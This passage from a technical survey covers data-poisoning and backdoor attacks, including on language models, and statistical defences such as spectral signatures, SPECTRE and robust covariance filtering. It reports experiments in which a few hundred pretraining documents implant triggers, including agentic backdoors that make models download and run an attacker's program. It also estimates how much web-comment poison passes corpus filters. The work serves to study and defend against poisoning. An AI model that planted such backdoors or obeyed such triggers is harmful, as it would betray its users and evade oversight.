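The filter protects the estimate of a mean but can leave a quarter of the bad records in the data, and keeping poison out of a model requires finding those records too. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) adapted the filter's central step, the search for a direction with too much variance, to find poison that creates backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally on most inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark on a photograph. Its accuracy on ordinary test data therefore does not reveal the attack.

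### From raw data to learned representations

Tran and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. They put a small mark on photographs of something else and added them to the training images for one label. Networks trained with 250 of these typically gave that label to around 90 percent of marked test images, while their accuracy on unmarked images stayed at the usual 92 to 93 percent.

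Searching for outliers among the photographs themselves did not work. A one-pixel mark changes only three of the 3,072 numbers in an image, and photographs of birds differ from one another by far more than that.

The poisoned images separate from the others only after training. The mark predicts the label very well, so the network's later layers tend to amplify it. Tran and colleagues therefore took their embeddings from a late layer of the network trained on the poisoned data. In an example with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the embedding lengths of the two groups overlapped considerably, but the groups separated clearly along the direction of greatest variance.

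This makes the method computationally demanding, since the defender has to train the model once to find the poison and again after removing it. The results also apply less directly to a corpus converted to vectors with a ready-made embedding model. Such a model never trained on the poisoned labels, so it is much less likely to amplify the mark.

### Spectral signatures

The method takes each label separately:

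1. Train the network on all the data and collect the embeddings of the records with that label.
2. Subtract their mean m and find the direction v in which they vary most (the top singular vector).
3. Score each record x by its squared distance from the mean along v, which is ((x − m)·v)².
4. Remove the records with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned records.

After doing this for every label, the defender retrains the network from scratch.

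In Tran and colleagues' main results, one round of removal left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images in each of eight attacks. With 250 poisoned images, it left between 0 and 57. Even with 57 left, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74 to 2 percent. A network trained on clean data mislabels 1.2 percent of marked images in the same way. The method also worked after they merged cats and dogs into a single label, which made the clean images more varied.

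A theorem in the paper gives a condition for success. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned records in every direction, and let D be the distance between their centres. If

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff along v separates the two groups, with less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. The required distance is 5.5σ at 20 percent contamination, 11σ at 5 percent, 24σ at 1 percent and 77σ at 0.1 percent. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6, so the method can succeed at smaller distances. But the trend is the opposite of the one for estimators. A larger share of poison does more damage to a mean or a covariance matrix, while here it makes the poisoned records easier to find, because together they add more variance.

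The defender also has to guess ε. If 250 poisoned images are mixed with 5,000 clean ones and the defender guesses 1 percent, the method removes 75 images, so at least 175 poisoned ones remain. If the guess is too high, the method removes more clean images than it needs to. Even with a correct guess, it removes many clean images when the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, because removing 375 images from each of ten labels deletes 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned.

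### When the poison hides in a quiet direction

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 with smaller amounts of poison and found that the method often failed. They proposed another method that uses robust estimates of the clean data's mean and covariance matrix. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed when the poisoned images were trucks with a one-pixel mark, labeled "deer".

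| Poisoned images added | Share of the label's images | Attack success with no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 9.1% | 94% | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 4.8% | 89% | 103 | 249 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 63% | 0 | 122 |
| 62 | 1.2% | 33% | 0 | 59 |
| 31 | 0.6% | 8% | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures deleted only clean images, and the attack's success rate rose from 63 to 83 percent after retraining. SPECTRE reduced the success rate to zero.

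The direction of greatest variance in the embeddings mainly reflects ordinary differences between photographs of deer. Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned images often differ from the clean ones in a direction where the clean images vary little. The poisoned images add too little variance there to make it the top direction, so the spectral signatures method scores images along the wrong direction.

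SPECTRE corrects for this by rescaling the data so that the clean records vary equally in every direction. To do this, it projects the embeddings of one label onto their top k singular directions and uses the filter to estimate the clean mean and covariance matrix, which determine the rescaling. It then scores the records and removes the highest-scoring ones. The number removed is again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned records.

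### Why ordinary rescaling can hide the poison

The ordinary covariance matrix would be much easier to compute, but its calculation includes the poisoned records. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) constructs an example in which rescaling with this matrix fails. In a numerical version of that example, the embeddings have 100 coordinates. Clean records have a variance of 100 in 99 directions and a variance of 1 in the last direction, u. Five percent of the records are poisoned, all at one point 8 units from the clean centre along u.

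Without rescaling, the variance is about 4 along u and about 95 in every other direction. The direction of greatest variance is therefore almost perpendicular to u. The poisoned records lie at the centre along that direction, so spectral signatures deletes only clean records.

Rescaling with the ordinary covariance matrix makes the variance exactly 1 in every direction, including u. The top direction is then arbitrary, and in 100 dimensions an arbitrary direction is nearly perpendicular to u. Rescaling with the clean covariance matrix leaves a variance of about 4 along u and slightly less than 1 elsewhere, so the top direction is u, and the poisoned records lie 8 standard deviations out along it.

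Robust distances would miss the poisoned records even with perfect estimates of location and scatter, because each poisoned record's squared distance from the clean centre is 64, while clean records average 100. To find the poisoned records, a method has to use the fact that they deviate together.

SPECTRE's score is a compromise between the robust distance and the position along the top direction. Let x̃ be a rescaled record, Σ̃ the average of the matrices x̃x̃ᵀ over all records, and ‖Σ̃‖ its largest eigenvalue. Then

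score = x̃ᵀQx̃ / trace(Q), with Q = exp( β(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

With β = 0, every direction has the same weight, so the score is the squared robust distance divided by the number of coordinates. With a very large β, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use β = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. With this setting, the poisoned records in the example score about 24 and the clean ones 1 on average.

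Both extremes can fail on real embeddings. When 500 poisoned images shared one mark, using only the top direction left 118 of them in the data, while using β = 4 left none. When 62 poisoned images carried three different marks, using the robust distance left 22, while using β = 4 left 5.

### How much the robust step contributes

Hayase and colleagues also ran their method without rescaling and with the ordinary covariance matrix. They kept the rest of the procedure the same, so the differences in results show what the robust estimate adds.

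| Poisoned images | Number added | Removed without rescaling | Removed with ordinary rescaling | Removed with robust rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-pixel mark | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Slightly perturbed images with plausible labels | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Computer-generated blends with plausible labels | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Rescaling with the robust estimate removed almost all of the poisoned examples that used the pixel mark or the periodic pattern, while ordinary rescaling removed only some of them. For the images with plausible labels, ordinary rescaling did just as well as the robust version. Contamination of 2 to 5 percent evidently does not always distort the ordinary covariance matrix enough to affect removal.

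Wang and colleagues later proved a guarantee for this kind of method. They assume that the clean and poisoned embeddings are both normally distributed, with the poisoned ones less spread out. The filter removes nearly all the poison if the distance between the two centres, measured in clean standard deviations, exceeds a constant times √(ln(1/ε) + ξ). Here ξ < 1 is an upper limit on the variance of the poisoned records relative to the clean ones. The term √(ln(1/ε)) rises only from 1.7 at 5 percent contamination to 2.6 at 0.1 percent. The corresponding requirement for spectral signatures, measured using the spread in the most variable direction, rises from 11 to 77. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable because the constant in the newer theorem is unspecified, but the newer requirement grows far more slowly as the poison gets rarer.

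### Records, dimensions and the choice of k

The original embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, and each label has about 5,000 records, or roughly 1.3 per dimension. At that ratio, an affine equivariant scatter estimator could tolerate at most about 11 percent contamination. The projection reduces the embeddings to k dimensions. Hayase and colleagues considered values of k up to about 100, which leaves at least 50 records per dimension.

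Even then, the theory behind the filter does not cover the experiment. In theory, estimating a covariance matrix with k = 100 at 5 percent contamination takes about k²/ε², or 4 million, records. SPECTRE's success with about 5,000 is an empirical result, obtained with contamination below 10 percent and at least 50 records per dimension. Several robust estimators did badly with five records per dimension. The result therefore does not show how SPECTRE would perform on a small slice with 20 percent contamination.

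If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction in which the poison differs from the clean data. If k is too large, it includes directions where the clean data have heavy tails, which distort the robust estimate. Defending against one attack required a k of at least 85, while another required at most 55. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5 percent of the poison on average but none in the worst case. With k fixed at 100, it removed 86.8 percent on average and 4 percent in the worst case.

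Hayase and colleagues choose k automatically. For each candidate value, they run the whole procedure, recompute the covariance matrix from the remaining records, rescale all the data with it and calculate the average score. A high average suggests the removed records were poisoned, because the cleaned covariance matrix makes them stand out. With this rule, SPECTRE removed 98.2 percent of the poison on average and 87.1 percent in the worst case. The rule also identified the attacked label in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time, so the defender does not have to delete records from every label. But Hayase and colleagues gave SPECTRE the true ε, which a real defender would have to estimate.

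### A fifth or more of the data poisoned

Wang and colleagues tested heavier contamination with fewer records in federated learning, where a server improves a model using updates from many clients, who keep their own data. They used 50 clients in each round and treated each client as one record, the average embedding of the client's images with the attacked label. They kept 32 coordinates of each record, which gave about 1.6 records per dimension, and made between 15 and 45 percent of the clients malicious.

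The next table shows how often the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 after long training. Wang and colleagues' proposed defence, "shadow learning", uses SPECTRE to select clients for a second model. It trains this model only briefly and checks its prediction whenever the main model predicts the attacked label.

| Malicious clients | SPECTRE alone | Shadow learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 76% | 1.4% |
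| 25% | 88% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 89% | 9.7% |
| 45% | 91% | 18.7% |

Breakdown seems the obvious explanation for the results in the middle column. With 50 records in 32 dimensions, an affine equivariant scatter estimator has a breakdown point of at most 18 percent, and three of the four rows exceed that. At 15 percent contamination, the guarantee of Wang and colleagues would need about 300,000 clients per round, ignoring constant factors.

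Two other results suggest that breakdown was not the main cause. SPECTRE alone eventually failed during the 12,000 training rounds even when only 3 percent of the clients were malicious. Shadow learning uses the same filter with equally few records, yet it kept the attack's success rate below 4 percent when a quarter of the clients were malicious. Its brief training cannot fully explain this, because on another image set the network learned the backdoor faster than its main task at that level of contamination, so the filter must have removed much of the poison.

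Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to "backdoor leakage". The filter misses a few malicious clients in each round, and their influence adds up over many rounds until the model learns the backdoor. A corpus filter that removes 95 percent of the poison may likewise leave more than the attacker needs.

Averaging over each client's images probably helped the filter by reducing noise, and it worked best when all clients had similar data. In a test of shadow learning on handwritten characters, each client had a different writer's work, and 15 percent of the clients were malicious. The attack succeeded 1 percent of the time when the server scored individual images, but 57 percent of the time when it had only an average over each client's images, because the natural differences between writers hid the malicious clients. A web corpus that mixes many topics and languages could hide poisoned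 documents in the same way.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, applied SPECTRE to very small sets of synthetic images, half of them poisoned. SPECTRE's accuracy ranged from 20 to 100 percent across four image collections. Half is the contamination limit for any estimator that gives a single answer, so the failures are consistent with breakdown and provide little evidence about how SPECTRE performs with less poison.

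### When poisoned and clean records do not separate

SPECTRE also failed on some CIFAR-10 attacks that involved very little contamination. Hayase and colleagues repeated their experiments with nine other pairs of labels. When all the poisoned images carried the same mark, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 every time. When the images carried three different marks, it removed more than 100 in four pairs but fewer than 50 in the other five, including 0 in two of them.

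Contamination of 2.4 percent with ample records is far below the level at which the estimator breaks down, and the same estimator did well on the other pairs. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images in an earlier layer, making their embeddings hard to tell apart. If so, a more accurate covariance matrix would not help. Embeddings from an earlier layer might, but the defender would have to know which layer to use.

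Some poisoning attacks aim to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang studied such attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They tested defences that delete anomalous records before training, including ones based on nearest neighbours and singular vectors. Despite these defences, 3 percent poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 percent and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 percent. Each poisoned record can pass as acceptable, but together the records shift the trained model a long way, so the failure resembles a large bias rather than a breakdown.

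Methods that protect a model's accuracy do not necessarily find backdoors. Tran and colleagues tried several that apply robust statistics during training, but these methods could not reliably detect the poisoned images.

Spectral signatures has also done poorly on tables of numbers and categories. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested it on five data sets with 2 percent poison and gave the defender the true ε. It failed in more than three quarters of the cases. The attacked class often had scores similar to those of the other classes, and the method deleted clean rows from every class, which lowered the model's accuracy. The similar scores suggest that the method failed because of poor separation, not a poor guess of ε. Since spectral signatures uses the ordinary covariance matrix, the result does not show whether robust rescaling would have helped.

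Of these tests, the one on code uses data most like the data behind language models. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) fine-tuned three models on 1,200 pairs of a task description and a Python program. In 5 to 20 percent of the pairs, the program was insecure but otherwise did what the description asked. The attack used no trigger, so poisoned and clean pairs differed only in details of the code.

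Spectral signatures found between 2 and 28 percent of the poisoned pairs, depending on the model and the amount of poison. The best overall result was for the model CodeT5+ at 20 percent contamination, where half of the flagged pairs were poisoned, but the method found only a quarter of all the poisoned pairs. If pairs were flagged at random, 20 percent of them would be poisoned. For another model, CodeBERT, the figure was only 3 percent at the same contamination level. This is far below the random rate, so the poisoned pairs must have lain closer to the centre than most of the clean ones.

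The detection rate was low partly because the method flagged too few pairs. The results for CodeT5+ imply that it flagged about 120 pairs whatever the amount of poison. At 20 percent contamination, 240 pairs were poisoned, so even a perfect ranking could have found only half of them. Improta attributes the weak precision to embeddings that do not separate secure from insecure code, which is plausible because the programs in both groups do the same things. Robust estimates of location and scatter cannot separate the groups if the embeddings do not.

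Improta got better results with Semgrep, a program that scans code for known insecure patterns and does not use embeddings. At 5 percent contamination, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. At 20 percent, it found 149 of 240 and wrongly flagged 38. Semgrep searches directly for the harmful content, so it can find poisoned records whether or not they are outliers, but it still missed about four in ten.

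## 2023–2026: language-model corpora, where very little poison suffices

The poisoned programs in Improta's experiment made up at least 5 percent of a small fine-tuning set. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, uses text from hundreds of millions of web pages or more. Few attackers could supply 5 percent of that, but much less is enough. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, three of four attacks with 0.1 percent poisoned data still had a measurable effect after the models were fine-tuned. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce nonsense, needed only 0.001 percent.

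### A number of documents, not a percentage

Larger corpora would be harder to poison if attackers needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's pretraining data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The backdoor was meant to make the model produce nonsense after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

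The attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's continuation by more than 50. Perplexity is high when a text is improbable. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model.

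The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

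Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour. They used poisoned pretraining documents to teach models to download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared in the input. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained on only clean data to act as agents that issue commands to a computer. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can occur in a user's own request. The table gives the success rates when 0.1 percent of the tokens were poisoned.

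| Model size | File path, single answer | File path, at least one of 32 answers | Rare string, single answer | Rare string, at least one of 32 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The headline figure of about 92 percent is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the command. The rate for a single answer is 51 percent. Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-answer measure suits a deployed agent because the agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, from 24 to 84 percent for the middle model size.

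A poison rate of 0.1 percent here means about half a million short documents. Hu and colleagues tried lower rates with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, in one training run each. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of the tokens, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 answers on 1.4 percent of prompts, and in 0.07 percent of single answers. With 50,000 documents it succeeded on 0.8 percent of prompts, so the difference is probably noise. In separate runs, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes. That many can teach a model to produce nonsense, but in these experiments they did not teach one to run an attacker's program, so the number needed depends on the behaviour.

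### From a web page to the training corpus

Both experiments put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get it through a web crawl and several filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much would get through if the attacker posted comments on other people's web pages.

They found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. On stored copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. They then processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. The text extractor, which discards menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 percent of the injected comments. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8 percent of the pages, a language filter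 passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what remained. Together the three filters let through 5.5 percent. The chance that a randomly chosen page carries injected text into the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 percent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, and only about 6,300 of those pages have comments. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2 percent, so the filters rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. The estimate of 186,000 pages is rough because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

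Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text into cleaner prose. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the random characters of a nonsense attack from about 99 percent of documents. When the poison was a plainly worded claim that one company is better than its competitor, it survived intact in 65 percent of documents.

Such claims affected the finished models less than the backdoor of Hu and colleagues did. When these claims made up 0.001 percent of the tokens, a pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the promoted company in 64 percent of comparisons, against 53 percent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank the gap from 11 percentage points to 2. It removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas the backdoor of Hu and colleagues became more reliable as models grew.

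### Why an accurate summary says little about poison

These shares are far below any high breakdown point, so breakdown is not a concern. A shortage of records per dimension is not a concern at this scale either. A billion documents with 768-dimensional embeddings give an n/p of 1.3 million, and the highest breakdown point an affine equivariant estimator can have is then within 0.0001 percentage points of 50%.

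The bias is negligible too. By the bias formula for the median, m poisoned documents among n can shift the median of a normal coordinate by about 1.25m/n standard deviations when m/n is small. The median's sampling error is 1.25/√n. The poison can therefore shift the median by more than sampling noise only if

m > √n,

which is about 32,000 for a billion documents. A set of 250 is far below this. Half a million would be above it, but would shift the median by only 0.0006 standard deviations, and an analyst could notice that only by already knowing the clean median to comparable precision.

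Computing a robust mean also doesn't help find the poison. Suppose the clean embeddings have variance 1 in every direction, and the 250 poisoned documents are identical copies that lie 27.7 from the centre, a typical distance for a clean document. The copies raise the variance in their direction by about 0.0002, while sampling noise alone raises the largest variance in any direction by about 0.0018. The filtering algorithm, which looks for directions with excess variance, would therefore stop immediately, with an accurate estimate of the mean but all 250 copies still in the corpus.

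Someone who wants only the typical properties of a corpus can ignore poison at this level, since even the ordinary mean would move by less than 0.00001 in this example. For that purpose, robust estimates are useful against spam and scraping errors, which can be far more common than poison.

### How many flags are correct

The usual cutoff flags 2.5 percent of clean normal records, or 25 million in a billion. If the corpus also contains 250 poisoned documents and the method flags all of them, about one flag in 100,000 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about 200 working years.

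The share of flags that are correct is the precision. If a method flags a share r of the m poisoned documents and a share f of the n − m clean ones, then

precision = rm / (rm + f(n − m)).

For half the flags to be correct, f must be no higher than about rm/n, which is at most one in four million here. A stricter cutoff lowers f, but it usually lowers r too. The next table shows both effects for a billion clean documents with 768-dimensional normal embeddings. In the last two columns, the poisoned embeddings have the same spread as the clean ones, but their centre is 10 standard deviations from the clean centre.

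| Clean documents flagged | Distance cutoff | False flags | Precision if all 250 are flagged | Poisoned documents flagged at a separation of 10 | Precision at a separation of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 29.1 | 25,000,000 | 0.001% | 170 | 0.0007% |
| 0.1% | 29.9 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 67 | 0.007% |
| 0.001% | 30.8 | 10,000 | 2.4% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.00001% | 31.5 | 100 | 71% | 1 | 1% |

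The strictest cutoff reduces the false flags to a manageable 100 but finds only one poisoned document. Real embeddings would give worse results, because their tails are unlikely to follow a normal distribution so far out.

The clean and poisoned centres are 10 standard deviations apart, so a cutoff 7 standard deviations from the clean centre, measured along the line between them, would catch nearly all the poisoned documents and probably no clean ones. But the defender does not know which direction to use, and 250 documents add too little variance to reveal it. The robust distance includes every direction, so noise from the other 767 dilutes the signal.

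Many poisoned documents will be much closer to the clean data than this. A 40-word comment on a 1,000-word page probably changes the page's embedding very little.

The holder of a corpus could also delete every flagged document without reading it. Precision then matters less, since losing 2.5 percent of a web corpus is small compared with what ordinary filtering removes. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters still need near-perfect recall, because an attack can succeed with very few remaining poisoned documents. Against the nonsense attack, for instance, a filter would have to remove 96 percent of 2,500 planted documents to leave 100, the number at which the attack failed.

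Some filters for other kinds of data come close to this. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-caption pairs, removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned pairs across 19 attack settings, along with 5.4 percent of the clean ones. At the same rates, filtering a corpus of a billion pairs would remove 54 million clean ones and leave about 250 of an attacker's 15,600 poisoned ones. Whether the loss of clean data is acceptable depends on which clean pairs the filter removes.

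### Many languages, genres and sources

The false flags can do harm because they are not a random sample of the corpus. Robust distances assume that the clean data form a single cluster, but a web corpus forms many because it mixes languages, genres and sources. *Rainproof* (2022) calls the single-cluster assumption the main drawback of the Mahalanobis distance, and shows that the internal features of translation models form several clusters even for ordinary input.

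Suppose 90 percent of a billion documents are in English and 10 percent are in another language, and the two groups' embeddings have the same spread but centres 20 standard deviations apart. A robust fit describes the English majority, as intended. The other documents have an average squared distance of 768 + 400 = 1,168 from the English centre, which is above the squared cutoff of 847, so the method flags nearly all 100 million of them.

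The ordinary covariance matrix would flag only about 4 percent of the same documents, because they stretch the matrix along the line between the two centres, which reduces their average squared distance to about 776. This is masking again, but here it protects legitimate text. A robust estimator is designed to prevent masking, so it treats a minority language the same way as a large block of spam. If two groups are equally large, an estimator fitted to half the records may fit either one and flag the other.

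Existing filters put rare text at a disadvantage, even without robust distances. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the list of blocked words behind C4, a widely used web corpus, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found that quality filters remove a larger share of the smaller Wikipedias. Small models trained on the filtered text in 50 languages mostly did about as well as models trained on the original text. The Cebuano model improved by 12 percent, largely because the filter had removed duplicate articles written by bots. But heavy filtering could hurt languages that have little text.

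The natural remedy is to fit each language, topic or source separately. *Rainproof* points out that text classifiers already reduce the problem by fitting one distance per class. The method also suits narrow, well-defined data better. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), Mahalanobis distances were much better than Euclidean ones at recognising requests outside a dialogue system's domain.

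Fitting each slice separately does not reduce the total number of false flags, since each fit still flags about 2.5 percent of its clean documents. It helps if the poison is concentrated. If all 250 poisoned documents were in one slice of 100,000, the method would flag about 2,700 documents, and up to 9 percent of those flags would be correct. Small slices with heavy contamination raise other problems, and an attacker can spread the poison out, as Hu and colleagues did over 10,000 topics and 50 writing styles.

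The choice of slice also affects what looks unusual. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) studied poisoned documents in collections that a language model searches to answer questions. Words such as "bypass" and "exfiltration" are rare in general collections but common in computer-security collections, so the same poisoned document is harder to detect in a security collection.

Another approach is to look for unusually similar documents, without using a centre. *CleanBase* (2026) does this for the same kind of searchable collection by linking each document to its nearest neighbours. When an attacker wrote five documents to influence the answer to one question, the documents' embeddings formed a tight cluster, while harmless documents on similar topics were more scattered. On the open web, reprinted articles and pages built from one template would also form tight clusters.

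### Computing cost and published tests

A robust fit is practical for a billion documents. The embeddings take up about 3 terabytes at 768 numbers each, and a modern graphics processor can do the roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ multiplications for one covariance matrix in minutes. Making the embeddings takes most of the computation. An embedding model with 110 million parameters, reading 1,000 tokens from each document, would need roughly 1 percent of the computation used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model. One with 7 billion parameters would need about 70 percent.

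Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel*, also identify memory and computing time as obstacles, and compress the embeddings to reduce both. Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs*, describe a related system that a company already runs on millions of web documents a day, but it removes unwanted passages from pages and does not look for poisoned documents. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE would take much more computation, since they first need a model trained on the poisoned data.

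As of December 2026, no known published study had tested embedding-based outlier detection against poison in a pretraining corpus. The closest evidence comes from much smaller data sets. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared a dozen detection methods on sets of 3,000 to 29,000 training texts. None of the methods was based on a robust covariance matrix. The anomalies were texts from a different category, such as spam among ordinary messages, and made up 12 to 62 percent of the test texts.

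Their results depended heavily on how well the embeddings separated the categories. On Reuters news stories, the best embedding had an average AUC of 92 percent across the detectors (random ranking gives 50 percent). With negative film reviews as the anomalies, the best average was 72 percent on one data set and 56 percent on another. Complex neural detectors had no advantage over simple ones, such as those that measure the distance to a text's nearest neighbours.

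*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a set of mathematics problems with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary training examples and contained nothing visibly harmful. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) applied spectral signatures, SPECTRE and other detectors to embeddings of instruction data but did not stop their attack. However, most of their data sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so those sets had no clean majority for a detector to fit.

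### Guarantees that count documents

A breakdown point limits the share of bad records, but the danger to a language model depends more on their number. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) builds on a defence that guarantees robustness to a given number of poisoned records. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each token of the answer. One poisoned record can affect at most one model. If the winning token leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, no change to k records can alter the result.

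Like a median, the vote can tolerate arbitrary behaviour from almost half the models. But protecting a token against 250 poisoned records requires a lead of at least 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. Each would learn from a small part of the data, and all would have to run for every answer. Ghitu and Wicker apply the method to fine-tuning, where splitting the data and voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. They report that the computation needed to run the models remains a substantial problem.

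## 2024–2026: parts of a corpus where contamination can reach 20 percent

In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 poisoned ones cannot noticeably change an estimate. But if all 250 concern one obscure product, and the corpus has only 750 other pages about it, they make up a quarter of the pages on that product, and the problems that statisticians measured at 20 percent contamination occur there. Heavy contamination in part of a corpus usually comes from material that nobody produced to change a model, such as machine-written pages, bad translations or careless labels.

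### Machine-written web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They estimate that in August 2026, 24 percent of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was 33 percent for English-only pages and 17 percent for pages without English. It was 29.5 percent on .com domains and 5.8 percent on .gov domains.

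Such estimates start from a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose it flags a share s of machine-written pages and a share f of human-written ones. If the true share of machine-written pages is ε, the detector flags a share q = sε + f(1 − ε) of all pages, so

ε = (q − f) / (s − f).

Visokay and colleagues measured f on crawls from before 2022, when the web contained very little machine-written text, and s on labelled test texts. Their statistical model combines two detectors and lets the error rates vary with language, text length and type of site. The 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent accounts for uncertainty about the error rates.

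The correction is large for some pages. The main detector flagged 4.5 percent of the old English-only pages but 28.5 percent of the old bilingual ones. In languages other than English, it caught only 36 percent of the machine-written test texts, which cover only some of the languages and come from 2023 models. If it catches half of the machine-written text in these languages on the web, the same number of flagged pages would imply that about 12 percent of non-English pages are machine-written instead of 17. The non-English figure is therefore less certain than its interval suggests.

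Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. They used the same main detector as Visokay and colleagues but did not correct for its errors. Their setup flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in 2021. If s, the share of AI pages it detects, is 72 percent, roughly the detector's rate on English test texts, correcting for errors raises their figure only to 13 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from different thresholds and definitions. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited, whereas Visokay and colleagues counted any detectable AI editing.

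Bestvater and colleagues also report that over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release show these signs. That figure is based on a small part of the sample, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, which ran the study.

Whether machine-written text counts as contamination depends on what the analyst wants to know. A page polished by a language model may be good training text, but it is misleading evidence of how people write. If such pages make up 24 percent of a slice and all score high on some measure, they can shift the slice's median on that measure by 0.41 standard deviations. Other slices have much less of this text. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* puts the effect of language models on Wikipedia articles at about 1 percent in certain categories.

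### Small languages

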